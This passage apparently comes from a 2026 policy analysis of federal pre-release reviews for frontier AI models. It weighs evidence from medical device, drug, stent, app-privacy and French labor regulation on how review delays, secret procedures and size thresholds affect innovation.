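On 30 June, with Fable 5 still offline and GPT-5.6 restricted to selected partners, the geopolitical forecasting firm Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that these limits could slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals a victory both in developing competing models and in selling them abroad. Both limits ended within ten days, but the forecast was reasonable at the time, since nobody outside the government knew how long the limits would last.

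Releases since June 2026 don't show Chinese developers taking the lead in capability. Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into one index, scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 in late September. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro that month, and put two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, at 45 and 44, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The gap of about 12 points is substantial, but the scores come from a single month, so it could have been wider in June and narrowed since. The Chinese scores also cover only open-weight models.

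Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released on 16 November, is a more direct competitor because Alibaba sells access to it without releasing the weights. TecAdmin calls it the cheapest frontier-class model of the month. It costs $4.50 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), while Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra cost $40. A foreign customer who switches to Qwen4-Max to save almost 90 percent probably would have switched even if GPT-5.6 had come out 13 days earlier.

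Stratfor's point about foreign sales is harder to dismiss than its point about innovation. The export controls targeted foreigners, and OpenAI warned that the limited preview of GPT-5.6 kept the model from its international partners. A foreign bank or ministry that saw an American model suddenly become unavailable has a good reason to want a second supplier, even if the model came back 19 days later. A decision to add one can take months to show up in sales figures.

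So far there is some evidence of the opposite reaction, at least among the general public. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, write that the administration's actions against the company made federal contractors cautious but were followed by a surge in public use of Claude. Those actions include the Pentagon's supply chain designation as well as the export controls, and new users may simply have liked the company's stand on surveillance and weapons. A proper test of the forecast would compare foreign sales of American and Chinese models before and after June, but few developers publish sales figures, and those figures are rarely detailed enough.

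## What studies of other industries say about regulation and innovation

The launches since June 2026 can't show how much of a burden federal reviews are, because too few models have gone through one and too much else changed at the same time. Economists have had better comparisons in other industries, where a rule started on a known date, applied only above a certain company size, or differed between two markets for the same product. Their studies suggest that a rule can hold back innovation by adding a fixed cost, delaying products, leaving companies unsure what the regulator wants, or giving them a reason to stay small. Each finding is relevant to AI only if a federal review creates the same problem.

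### Medical devices and unclear procedures

The complaint that companies can't plan for a secret test has a close parallel in medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a high-risk device before anyone can sell it. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared the first device of each new kind with the second. The first spent 34 percent longer in the approval process, a difference of 7.2 months, which implies waits of about 28 months for the first device and 21 for the second.

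Stern found that a device's approval time depended heavily on uncertainty about the procedure and had little to do with how new the technology was. Companies didn't know which data to collect, and the FDA didn't know how to assess results from different kinds of trials, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. After the FDA published guidance on nine kinds of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months.

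The data run from 1977 to 2007, but the guidance result is based on only nine kinds of device. The FDA also chose when to write guidance. If it wrote guidance after its reviewers had learned to judge a kind of device, approvals would have sped up somewhat even without the guidance.

The cost of the delay is even less certain. In a 2014 version of *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern estimated it at about 8 percent of a product's expected lifetime revenue. In the published paper, she used a different measure and estimated it at more than 7 percent of the cost of bringing a device to market. She describes both as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

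Financially constrained firms seem to avoid being first with a new kind of device. Their share among pioneers was 25 to 52 percent lower than among followers. This fits the idea that they can't afford an unpredictable wait, though they may also be less able to invent such a device.

A developer entering its first federal AI review is in much the same position as a medical device pioneer, because the document that explains the procedure is secret. It is worse off in one respect, since FDA guidance is public and lets later device makers benefit from what the agency has learned. Only OpenAI and the officials know what OpenAI learned from the review of Astra, so the next new developer has to learn the procedure from the beginning, however many reviews came before.

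The 30-day limit makes the problem milder, because once a model is covered, confusion about what to submit can't extend the review by seven months. It could still delay the earlier steps, which have no deadline.

The problem may also fade faster for AI than it did for devices. Earlier studies had found that the first drug of its kind had an advantage in the approval process. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* quotes Stern's explanation that drugs are fairly similar to one another and have been regulated for decades, while devices vary much more. All frontier models face the same kind of cyber benchmark, so reviewers can probably reuse most of what they learn from one model when they test the next. AI models are closer to drugs in this respect, and resemble devices only in the short history of their reviews.

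Stern's result strengthens the case for publishing the procedure in the August framework. FDA guidance would be a good model because it explains what an application should contain and how reviewers will evaluate it.

Some AI products already go through device approval, because software that helps diagnose or treat patients can legally count as a medical device. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* covers the European rules for such software and uses Stern's distinction between unfamiliar technology and unclear application requirements. It identifies lack of knowledge as an obstacle to entering the market, especially for start-ups, and describes the extra skills companies need as an added cost. It does not measure how many products these obstacles stopped.

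Research on AI rules in general has hardly gone further than this. The rules for frontier models are recent, and they cover so few companies that economists would have little data for the statistical methods they use elsewhere.

### Drugs and faster review

Starting in 1992, the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts made American drug companies pay fees to the FDA and required the agency to review new drugs faster in return. The time to approval fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the fall, or six to seven months, to the acts. Most of that effect came in the first five years. Their figure depends on an estimate of how approval times would have changed without the acts.

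Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, asked whether the extra speed was worth the risk. They estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their "extreme upper bound" for the harm was about 56,000 years of life lost, based on drugs that companies submitted under the acts and later withdrew for safety reasons. Drug makers gained $11 billion to $13 billion, even though they paid the fees.

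The gain in life-years was calculated from economic benefits, not by counting patients. The margin looks less secure in dollars. Philipson and Sun estimate that society gained $18 billion to $31 billion in total and lost at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion from reduced safety. The smallest gain exceeds the largest loss by only $1.4 billion.

This is good evidence that slow review is expensive and that funding reviewers can save more than it costs. AI reviews could easily be slow too if CAISI is short of staff. An industry that loses more from waiting than it would pay in fees should want a better-staffed tester. OpenAI's proposed deadline only partly resembles the drug acts, because a drug company whose review ran late still had to wait for approval.

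These amounts don't apply to AI models. The acts saved more than six months per drug, while the whole review window for an AI model is at most one month. A patient waiting for a new drug may also have no other treatment, whereas most customers waiting for a new AI model can keep using the old one.

Even a short delay, however, can take up a large share of an AI developer's lead. According to Smith School of Business, the seven months that a device pioneer lost were 16 to 21 percent of the time it could expect to have the market to itself. Thirty days would be a larger share, about three-fifths, of a typical stay at the top of Epoch AI's index. The comparison exaggerates the AI developer's loss, because it has competitors the whole time and keeps selling after it loses first place.

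*The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of research on the EU's medical device rules, notes that the claim that delays under these rules reduce innovation long rested mainly on companies' own reports. It describes a 2026 economic model based on patent terms. A patent's term begins when the inventor files for it, so each extra month of assessment leaves one month less of protected sales.

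In the model, three more years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU market by about 13 percent. The review gives a narrow range around this figure but cautions that it depends on the model's assumptions. A technical lead over rivals protects an AI developer more than patents do, and no law can extend that lead to make up for a slow government review.

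### Stents and the value of testing

Required testing can also benefit buyers enough to justify the delay. The best evidence concerns coronary stents, small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. The European Union required makers to show that a stent was safe. The FDA also required evidence that it was effective, which often meant a large randomized trial. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compared the two systems using monthly records of prices and purchases at European and American hospitals from 2004 to 2013.

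The American rule clearly burdened companies and limited doctors' choices. European doctors could choose among 39 stents on average, compared with 11 for American doctors. Of the products sold in Europe, 81 percent never reached the United States, though these made up only 23 percent of the stents that European hospitals used. The rest reached the United States 10 months later than Europe. Recruiting more patients added about nine months to the trials, or roughly $14 million per device at the industry's own estimate of $1.6 million a month.

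In return, doctors learned from the trials which stents worked. European hospitals were already using many stents that were still in American trials, so Grennan and Town could see how European doctors responded. Use of those stents increased and became steadier over time. Use of stents outside the American trials showed neither change. Doctors learned almost nothing from everyday use, probably because nobody systematically recorded the results for each stent.

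Grennan and Town estimate that the total benefit to Europe could have risen by as much as 3 to 7 percent if it had required more testing. In their model, the best policy would have made trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than European rules did, and American policy was statistically indistinguishable from that best policy. Europe also benefited from American tests that it didn't require itself. If the United States had tested as little as Europe, the total benefit to Europe would have fallen by 6.4 percent.

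These results cover one product over ten years. Both systems required safety tests, so the study can't measure the value of safety testing itself. It also uses simplified cases to represent how companies decide whether to enter the market. If long trials discouraged companies from developing stents at all, the results could leave out some of the harm those trials caused.

Federal AI reviews lack most of the benefit that Grennan and Town measured, because a hospital or bank considering a model can't see the results. The main benefit of the reviews, a head start for defenders, goes largely to people who will never buy the model. Customers therefore have little reason to pay for that benefit. This is an argument for government involvement, but the stent study doesn't address it. A short public summary of each review could give customers some of the benefit that doctors got from published trials.

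The study also bears on how much testing should happen before a release. If doctors could learn as much after a stent went on sale as they did from trials, at no extra cost, welfare would rise by an estimated 15 to 18 percent. Hosted AI models come closer to this condition than stents did, because the developer can watch how people use a model and withdraw it. So a review before release doesn't have to catch everything. This reasoning doesn't extend to open-weight models, which the August framework reportedly exempts.

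### Apps and fixed costs

A study of mobile apps reached a much more negative conclusion about regulation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. It found that about a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect and that the number of new apps then fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much, so some of the missing apps were ones people would have wanted. The paper estimates that users would get 32 percent less benefit from apps in the long run.

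The main mechanism is a fixed cost. A developer has to update its privacy policy, get legal advice and appoint someone to protect users' data, whether the app has a hundred users or a million. The law also restricted targeted advertising, which reduced some developers' revenue.

In a survey of 650 German app developers that accompanied the study, 85 percent mentioned administrative burdens and 48 percent mentioned additional costs. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey didn't include developers who had left the business, so it may understate the effect.

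A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) attributes most of the drop to Google. In December 2017 Google announced that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, nearly two months before the law took effect, and another half a million by the end of April. Apple's store was subject to the same law but had no similar drop. It lost about 10 percent of its apps over the quarters after the law took effect, close to its earlier rate of loss. Europe provided less than 18 percent of the Play Store's revenue.

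Janßen and colleagues considered changes in Google's policies and concluded that these came too early or too late to explain the drop, but the critics reply that Janßen and colleagues missed the cleanup.

The critics seem to be right that the study can't separate the law's effect from that of Google's cleanup, so its estimate that the law eliminated a third of all apps is probably too high. But Apple is an imperfect comparison because it charges developers $99 a year and had always removed outdated apps, so it presumably had fewer neglected apps to lose. The survey also makes it hard to believe that the law had no effect. The study is decent evidence that fixed costs drive out some small products, but its estimate of how many is unreliable.

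Little of this applies to a review process that covers only the few developers whose models can hack as well as Mythos. The privacy law covered every app with European users, including apps that earned almost nothing. The app study would become relevant if officials lowered the threshold far enough to include start-ups.

### French firms near the 50-employee line

French labor law becomes much stricter when a company reaches 50 employees. For example, the company must create a works council with its own budget, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied 182,347 French firms, most of them small, between 1994 and 2007 to see whether companies avoided innovating to stay below 50 employees.

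Larger firms are generally more likely to hold patents, but the share of firms with a patent dropped sharply just below 50 employees. A second test used changes in foreign demand for the goods that each firm already exported. When demand rose by 10 percent, firms on average filed about 1.1 percent more patents, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less. This is convincing evidence that firms avoided reaching 50 employees, because it's hard to think of another reason why firms of exactly that size would respond less to growing demand.

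The estimate for the whole economy is less certain. Aghion and colleagues calculate that the rules work like a tax of about 2.6 percent on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7 percent. This would lower France's yearly growth from about 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The calculation requires applying their model to firms far from the 50-employee line. Under different assumptions about how research spending turns into patents, the loss ranges from 2.9 to 9.2 percent. When they allow for uncertainty in the size of the tax, the middle half of their results runs from about 1 to 10.5 percent.

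They also found that the rules discouraged only minor innovations. Among the 10 percent of patents that later inventors cited most, the drop at companies with just under 50 employees was barely visible. This is probably because companies will accept the burden of growing past that size for a breakthrough but not for a small improvement.

Other studies of labor rules differ even on the direction of the effect. Aghion and colleagues cite one study that found more innovation in American states that had strengthened workers' protection against dismissal, and another that found lower productivity and employment after the same changes in state law. They also cite a comparison across countries in which such protection reduced radical innovation but not minor improvements, the opposite of what they found in France. General statements that regulation helps or harms innovation are therefore not much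 use, because the effect depends on what the rule requires and who has to comply.

The federal threshold is harder to avoid than the French one. A business owner can count employees and stop at 49, but a developer can't see the classified threshold. It could try to stay below the threshold by making its model worse at hacking. That would remove some of the danger the review is meant to find, but it might also make the model worse at ordinary programming. For some developers, publishing the weights would be an easier way to avoid review, if the reported exemption is real.

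The French rule also imposes duties that continue for years once a firm hires its fiftieth employee, while an AI developer faces a limited review of one model. If Sacks is right that the process doesn't cover routine upgrades, the federal rule would not apply to minor improvements, which suffered most in France.

Some of the proposed laws would set a visible threshold, such as the revenue threshold in Anthropic's framework. Few companies in such a fast-growing market would stay below it to save staff time worth a fraction of a percent of their revenue, though the framework's audits and the power to block a release would strengthen the incentive.

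### Which findings apply to AI reviews

The French study has the most convincing evidence of cause and effect near its threshold, but it describes a problem that federal reviews are unlikely to create in the same form. Stern's evidence is less tidy, but she describes the problem that a secret procedure is most likely to create, which is that the company and the regulator are both unsure what an application should contain. She also found that approvals sped up once the procedure was public, so publishing the procedure is a simple remedy with some evidence behind it.

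The evidence on slow review is nearly as strong, and the direction of the effect applies to AI even if its size does not. Companies suffer when officials can't finish reviews on time, and experience with the drug acts suggests that companies gain more from faster review than they lose in fees. Whether slow review becomes a serious burden in AI depends mostly on the step that has no deadline. Fixed costs matter much less as long as reviews cover only the largest developers.

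On benefits, the drug study favors faster approval and the stent study favors longer testing, but these findings are compatible because they concern different stages. The drug acts reduced the time applications spent with the regulator, while the stent trials produced new evidence that doctors used. By that standard, a month of review could be well worth the delay if testers use it to find and help repair serious flaws, but it would be wasted if the model were only waiting for a tester to be free.

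If Stern's explanation holds for AI, a company in its first federal review will probably wait longer than OpenAI or Anthropic would for a similar model, and the difference should shrink once the government publishes its procedure.
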